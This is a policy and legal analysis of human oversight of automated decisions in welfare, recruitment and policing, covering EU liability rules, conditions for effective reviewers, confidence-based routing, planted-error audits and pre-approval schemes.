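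Discrimination law does shift the burden of proof. Under the EU's equality directives, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. The claimant still needs those initial facts. In the 2012 *Meister* case, the CJEU ruled that a rejected job applicant had no right to know whom the employer had hired, but that a court could take the employer's refusal to tell her into account. Counting wages twice is not in itself discrimination, but the cleaner might have a claim if she belongs to an ethnic minority and the software mostly does this to people from that minority because more of them work irregular shifts. She would not have to show that anyone intended to discriminate or that the caseworker was careless.

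Under public law, an authority with discretion generally has to exercise it, so the person affected could also argue that an official who follows every automated score has not made a decision. Depending on national law, she may be able to see her case file and demand reasons.

### Who can be sanctioned

These laws mostly target organisations:

| Law | Who answers | Main consequences | The individual reviewer |
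|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | Orders, compensation, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Normally not liable when following instructions |
| AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | Provider and deployer | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, generally whichever is higher | Not liable as an employee, but a self-employed professional can be the deployer |
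| EU discrimination law | Usually the employer, service provider or public body | Compensation or other penalties set by national law | Depends on national law |
| Public law | The authority | A court annuls the decision, and sometimes awards damages | Usually faces discipline at most, though claimants can sue some officials personally |

European data protection law makes it hard for organisations to shift liability onto their staff. When a lawyer sued the German legal database company juris for sending him advertising after he had objected, the company blamed an employee for not following instructions. The CJEU ruled in 2024 that this was not enough to escape liability. It had already ruled in December 2023 that regulators can fine a company without identifying the individual responsible.

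Public bodies have more protection, because both the GDPR and the AI Act let member states decide whether regulators may fine them. The cleaner's city might therefore face only an order to change its procedure.

Suppliers are harder to hold responsible, which supports that part of Green's argument. Under the GDPR, the city is responsible because it decides how to use the cleaner's data, and the supplier may have only limited duties. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's oversight duties could make supplier and deployer jointly responsible under the GDPR. This would help claimants, but a supplier could object that designing a product is different from deciding how a city uses people's data. The AI Act will let regulators fine suppliers directly, but it gives the cleaner no right to compensation.

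The individual reviewer is most exposed to discipline, criminal charges and, in some countries, personal lawsuits. The Kentucky detective Ryan Kilmer is defending one over an arrest based on a face recognition match. Wagner argues that people should be liable in proportion to their control, and points to an EU regulation on reporting aviation incidents that calls for a "just culture", in which organisations do not punish front-line staff for actions that fit their training and experience, but do not tolerate gross negligence. Under that rule, the cleaner's caseworker should not be punished for missing the duplicated month in forty seconds, but might be if they had ample time and the payslips were on the screen. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the same time stamps, screen records and workload targets that the cleaner struggles to obtain.

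## Ways to make oversight effective and to test it

The city already has the time stamps, screen records and workload targets that an investigator would need to judge the caseworker who handled the cleaner's case. It could use them to find out whether its caseworkers can catch a duplicated month before a claimant loses their flat, and redesign the job if they can't.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

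Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define effective oversight by its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
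- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or whose work is too dull for anyone to stay attentive, may be unable to.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting aim.

A caseworker does not meet the first condition if a manager reverses every approval that contradicts the score, even though the caseworker has an "approve" button. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option.

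Philosophers commonly set the first three conditions for moral responsibility too. So a caseworker who could not see the payslips was not an effective reviewer, and was not morally responsible for missing the error. People in this position seem to feel the same way. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash. This finding concerns their feelings and doesn't show how well they would have done with a real choice.

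The definition requires "sufficient" knowledge, which is a practical weakness because it is hard to know in advance how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave the word vague on purpose because different tasks need different amounts. An office can use the four conditions to find out why its reviewers fail, but it still has to test whether they do.

The EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that reviewers must be able to override the system when appropriate. The change draws attention to reviewers who are afraid of their managers, but agency overlaps with the power to intervene. The change also drops fatigue and boredom from the list, although the EDPS discusses them elsewhere.

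### What the organisation has to provide

A caseworker can't order a new screen or hire colleagues. The EDPS accordingly assigns most of the work to organisations. The Dutch data protection authority does the same in its guidance, which it published in July 2025 after consulting on a draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Applied to the cleaner's city, their recommendations look roughly like this:

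| Condition | What the organisation should provide | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | A working way to override results and correct data | The caseworker can delete the duplicated month |
| Information | The underlying records, the reasons for a result and the system's known weaknesses | The payslips appear next to the payroll entries |
| Agency and self-control | Enough time, varied work and no punishment for justified overrides | The caseworker can spend ten minutes on a difficult file |
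| Fitting intentions | A clear role, without targets that conflict with it | The manager does not rank staff by files closed |

The Dutch draft is the more practical of the two documents because it consists largely of questions that an office can put to its own staff. In one of its examples, a manager receives an automatic warning about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has confused two people. The manager lacks the power to correct the mistake, having never learned how to change the record. In another example, an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers gives its reviewers the wrong intentions by telling them and the algorithm's designers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

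The draft also discusses the Polish job centres, where clerks rarely overruled the computer. A trainer who had helped design the tool reportedly warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants training to tell reviewers explicitly that they can reject a result without facing negative consequences.

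Neither document creates new legal duties. The EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation, and some respondents to the Dutch consultation asked what legal status the guidance would have (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025)). The Dutch guidance still matters legally because it describes the kind of involvement that takes a decision outside Article 22. It leaves other parts of that article open, such as when an effect on someone is significant (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025)).

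In August 2025 the authority urged the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst), which was at the centre of the childcare benefits scandal, to plan a test of its automated selection tools against Article 22 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025)). In its reply, the Belastingdienst listed the authority's concerns. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet show that it did.

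### Judging before seeing the recommendation

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have the caseworker decide before seeing the score. The caseworker adds up the cleaner's income from the payslips, records that she qualifies, and only then sees the recommendation to refuse. The screen now shows that the two conclusions differ, and someone has to explain why.

Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing. Green cites studies by Buçinca and colleagues and by Green and Chen as evidence that cognitive forcing can improve the decisions people make with an algorithm. Sterz and colleagues are more cautious, reporting that making people think about a case first seems to counter anchoring only partly and makes them like the system less. An office that judges its software by staff satisfaction might therefore remove such a feature even if it improves decisions.

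The method also shows how often caseworkers change a correct first judgement to match a wrong score. If they do so often, the office has good evidence of automation bias, which a simple override rate can't provide. But caseworkers have to do the whole assessment by hand, so the method saves little work, and it is unsuitable when a decision has to be immediate. An office could require it for a random tenth of files and for every refusal that would leave someone unable to pay rent.

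### Equal effort and enough time

The British Home Office reportedly made officials explain why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers may leave a wrong result alone if overriding it means filing a report. The obvious solution is to require a reason either way, which need not take longer. A one-minute note on each of forty files takes 40 minutes in total, while five-minute explanations of ten overrides take 50.

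There is little direct evidence for this measure. Green lists written justification for overrides among the practices researchers still need to evaluate. Staff could easily paste the same sentence into every file, but a note that has to mention a specific fact, such as the income on the latest payslip, would be harder to fake.

A minimum review time is even easier to get around, because a caseworker can leave a file open without reading it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that less time makes intervention less meaningful, but that no single figure suits every decision. It recommends using a trial to find out how long reviewers need. Suppose careful caseworkers take six minutes per file. Each can review 70 files in a seven-hour day, compared with 630 at forty seconds per file. To allow six minutes instead of forty seconds, the city needs nine times as many caseworkers or has to send them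 far fewer files. If it does neither, they won't have six minutes for each file, even if its manual requires it.

### Choosing which files a person sees

Most offices will prefer to send fewer files to human reviewers. The usual idea is to let software handle the cases where its confidence is high and refer the uncertain ones to a person, but that confidence can depend heavily on the method used to measure it.

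*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested eight reasonable set-ups for having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. The set-ups differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples. They were about equally accurate, agreeing with human coders on 68% to 70% of questions. But the same rule, referring any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person, would have referred 41.0% of answers under one set-up and 0.9% under another.

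With the standard set-up, the rule worked reasonably well: it referred 36.0% of the answers, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule referred almost nothing and accuracy barely changed. This may partly be an artefact, because the procedure could take the score from a point in the text before the final answer. Yorke also did not observe human reviewers. But an office that buys such a tool could make the same mistake and wrongly believe that a person sees every doubtful case.

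Agreement between systems is not a safe substitute for confidence when deciding which questions to refer to a person. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. The coders may have been wrong on some of these, but a rule that refers only questions on which the systems disagree would have referred none of them.

Sterz and colleagues describe a more rigorous method called conformal prediction. The software gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the software decides. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, this made joint decisions more accurate. But the guarantee holds only on average over all cases, so the software can still give a single, wrong answer for most people with irregular shifts.

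A rule that refers files only when the system's confidence is low would probably miss the cleaner's file, but a rule that refers every file in which payroll records and declared income disagree would catch it. The city should also refer some files at random to learn what its rules miss. It also needs an exception under Article 22 for refusals that nobody reviews.

### Colleagues and training

A second reviewer can help if the two people judge separately. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person sees the first decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. The sequential version is cheaper but makes the second judgement less independent, as with face matches. In the parallel version, the office could hide the score from one caseworker and limit discussion to the files on which the two disagree.

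When a decision requires knowledge of both benefit law and the software, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, suggests that people with each kind of knowledge work as a team. A caseworker who notices three claims in a week in which a month's wages were counted twice could then ask whether the payroll feed is faulty, which could help hundreds of claimants instead of three.

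Training works best when it includes the system's mistakes. The EDPS cites research in which people who had experienced failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. Green cites other studies in which training reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The city could show new caseworkers twenty old files with duplicated wages. The caseworkers would probably get better at spotting that error, but perhaps not at spotting errors nobody has discovered yet.

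Reviewers also need to be motivated. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three experts to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. Some also liked choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which would do little to help students whose answers were hard to grade. The study is small and recorded how people experienced the task rather than how many errors they caught, but it suggests that an office should tell reviewers where to look rather than leave the choice to them.

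### Planted errors and known answers

The evidence for most of these measures is partial or comes from other workplaces, so an office has to check whether they work for its own staff. Override rates and review times are the easiest figures to collect. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. On its own, that figure shows only that officers can have caught errors in at most 5% of cases, and review times show only how long a file was open.

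A better test is to give reviewers a wrong recommendation on purpose and see what they do. X-ray screening already does this through Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they found them. The EDPS recommends it mainly to keep people alert, but it also produces a detection rate. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes something similar called "mystery shopping", where the organisation plants misleading data or results and checks whether reviewers object. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the authority's final guidance also calls for ongoing monitoring, including of override rates.

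Planted errors can backfire if staff think their employer is trying to catch them out. The Dutch draft warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. Reviewers may also start overriding everything that looks odd, so a test should include correct recommendations too. The results are more useful for judging the office than for punishing individuals.

### An audit of 400 files

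Suppose the cleaner's city decides 10,000 claims a year with the software's advice. The city audits a random sample of 400, including files that caseworkers left unchanged. Auditors work out the correct result for each from the original documents, without seeing the score or the decision. The city also slips 60 invented files with wrong recommendations into the normal queue and removes them before any notice goes out.

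| Files | Number | What the caseworkers did |
|---|---|---|
| Real, software wrong | 40 | Corrected 12 (30%) |
| Real, software right | 360 | Wrongly changed 9 (2.5%) |
| Invented, software wrong | 60 | Corrected 33 (55%) |

The city's own statistics would show only that caseworkers changed 21 of the 400 real results, an override rate of 5.25%. The audit shows that they reduced the number of wrong decisions from 40 to 37, a small improvement for the cost of the salaries of everyone who reads the files.

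The caseworkers did much better on the invented files than on the real ones, either because the planted errors were too easy to spot or because the caseworkers recognised the test. A city that tested only with planted errors would have believed that its caseworkers catch more than half of all errors.

The invented files are still useful because the city knows exactly what is wrong with each. Suppose 20 leave out a child, 20 use an old rent and 20 count a month's wages twice, and caseworkers correct 17, 12 and 4 of them respectively. They may have missed most of the wage errors because their screen shows the payroll total without the monthly entries. The city could add the entries, plant 20 new files with the same error and see whether caseworkers correct more of them.

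With only 40 real errors, a measured rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate of about 18% to 45%. To learn whether caseworkers protect migrants as well as others, a city would need a much larger sample, or one that deliberately includes more migrants.

The audit also doesn't help most of the victims. If 37 of the 400 decisions sampled are wrong, about 925 of all 10,000 should be, and the city can name only 37 of the people affected. The EDPS makes the same objection to sampling in general, because sampling happens after the decision and does nothing directly for people outside the sample. To find the others, the city would have to search for similar cases, for example by looking for identical payroll entries in every file.

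The audit would not reveal some mistakes. Auditors who use the same records as the caseworkers will miss hardship that no record shows and people who gave up before applying. If the question is whether an unusual hardship justifies an exception, two careful auditors may disagree, leaving no known answer to compare with the caseworker's decision. Auditors also take the rules as given. If they had accepted Robodebt's averaging of annual income, they would have marked unlawful debts as correct.

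### Proof and approval before use

An audit like this takes place after the city has bought the software and begun to refuse people. Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require much of the work beforehand. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm for the decision. The justification would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests for the task and outsiders can inspect its code and training data.

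| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people, with software if research shows that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with software if research shows that it helps | Only people |

This scheme would split the cleaner's claim between software and a person. Adding up wages takes almost no discretion, so well-tested software could do it with a light check. Deciding whether a hardship justifies an exception takes a good deal of discretion, so a person should do it.

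An agency that wants people and software to work together must also show that the combination works. Green proposes experiments with ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the system. The agency would plan how to monitor those staff afterwards, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities. The default assumption would be that human oversight fails until someone shows otherwise. None of the policies in Green's 2022 survey required testing the combination before adoption.

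The agency would then publish its case and wait for approval. Green bases this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's permission, after a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology. Publishing the case would make it harder to blame a caseworker later, because named leaders would already have claimed in public that caseworkers could oversee the system. However, approval could become a formality if councillors with a long agenda skim the supplier's report, as caseworkers may skim files.

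Laux's proposal of "institutionalised distrust", which the EDPS summarises, responds to that kind of worry with an idea from democratic theory, that people can trust an institution more when its rules assume that office-holders may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. Organisations would have to justify their systems, as under Green's plan, but Laux also wants rules for the overseers. They would serve limited terms or rotate, decide in groups and have narrow mandates, so that no one grows too close to the supplier or gains too much control. People affected could go to court, and organisations would publish how oversight works and how well it did in tests.

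Rotation would suit the city's auditors better than its caseworkers, who need experience to recognise an unusual file. Laux accepts that such rules would not make AI systems risk-free. The EDPS, citing the Joint Research Centre's study of recruiters and bankers, adds that they may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased. For example, a committee whose members all want fewer benefit payments will probably not distrust software that refuses too many claims.

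### Uses that no reviewer can repair

The EDPS and Green both want some systems banned. The EDPS gives the example of emotion recognition in recruitment. If software can't reliably infer from a face whether an applicant is honest, the best a recruiter could do is ignore every result, so paying for both the software and the recruiter would be pointless.

Green's examples are predictive policing and police use of face recognition, which several American cities and states have restricted. Critics object that even accurate face recognition would let the police track anyone anywhere. People who accept some police use of it will want strict conditions like Detroit's instead. Testing reviewers cannot settle that disagreement.

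### Costs, delays and lost benefits

All of this is expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier doubted that lawmakers would even require testing every high-risk system for automation bias. A small town can't run experiments on its own, but fifty towns that use the same benefits software could share one study and each do a small audit of their own staff. The supplier could reasonably pay for part of it.

Delay is a stronger objection, because people can also suffer when an agency does *not* use a good tool. In the randomised trial in child protection, children whose social workers could consult a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A county that spent two years on hearings before using a similar tool might have protected its residents' rights but left some children to suffer injuries that the tool could have prevented. Green's plan also requires evidence before an agency may start using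 a tool, yet the most convincing evidence in the trial came from using one in real cases.

The sensible course is to approve a limited trial first, with a comparison group and an end date, and to require results before wider use. A trial is easier to justify when the score only adds information, as it did there, than when a wrong result stops someone's rent money. For benefits, the city could run the software alongside its existing procedure for some months and compare the results without acting on the software's output, which would harm nobody.

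Losing a system's benefits is also a reason not to ban it, but only if those benefits are real. An employer who has to give up emotion recognition loses very little if the technology never worked.

### Standards without a pass mark

No general rule yet sets how many errors a city's caseworkers should catch. Yorke also examined 37 British and EU documents current in October 2026, including the AI Act. They call for organisations to test AI systems and have people review the results when much is at stake, but mostly let organisations choose the measures and the acceptable level. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, but does not specify which. A British testing framework gives an example threshold of more than 80% of sampled outputs being "acceptable". It also recommends testing whether cases reach a person when they should,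 and whether users without technical knowledge notice mistakes.

Giving providers some freedom over how they test is reasonable, since a system that might miss a tumour needs a different threshold from one that might misfile a letter. But this freedom also lets a provider choose a test that its product will pass. The EDPS sees an urgent need for standard ways to measure how well human oversight performs.

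The EU's technical standards are the natural place for requirements to test oversight. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems, covering human oversight among other subjects. These standards ran late, which helped to delay the AI Act's duties. The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Both the standards and the guidelines could call for detection rates from realistic tests with the intended users. However, a provider can test only under the conditions it expects, and a standard for providers will not stop a city from giving its caseworkers only forty seconds to review a case.

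### The 2027 action on automated recruitment

Data protection authorities don't have to wait for the standards, because Article 22 already applies. The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national authorities work together, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the authorities will look at tools that screen candidates, and at people's rights to access their data and not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) found that both employers and applicants are using AI far more in recruitment.

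The action may be modest. National authorities choose whether to take part and which employers to approach. Depending on national procedure, they may only gather facts or may open investigations. In December 2026 they had not yet agreed on a common method, which could be a questionnaire or an audit guide.

Questionnaires can miss failures of oversight. Most of the employers who spoke to the British regulator sincerely thought that their tools only supported decisions, and would have said so if asked in a questionnaire. Privacy Track, a company that sells privacy software, advises employers to collect override rates and review times and to check what recruiters can see. An authority could ask for the same records and a sample of rejected applications. It could then have experienced recruiters assess those applications without the ranking, and find out how many people the employer rejected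 without anyone reading their applications.
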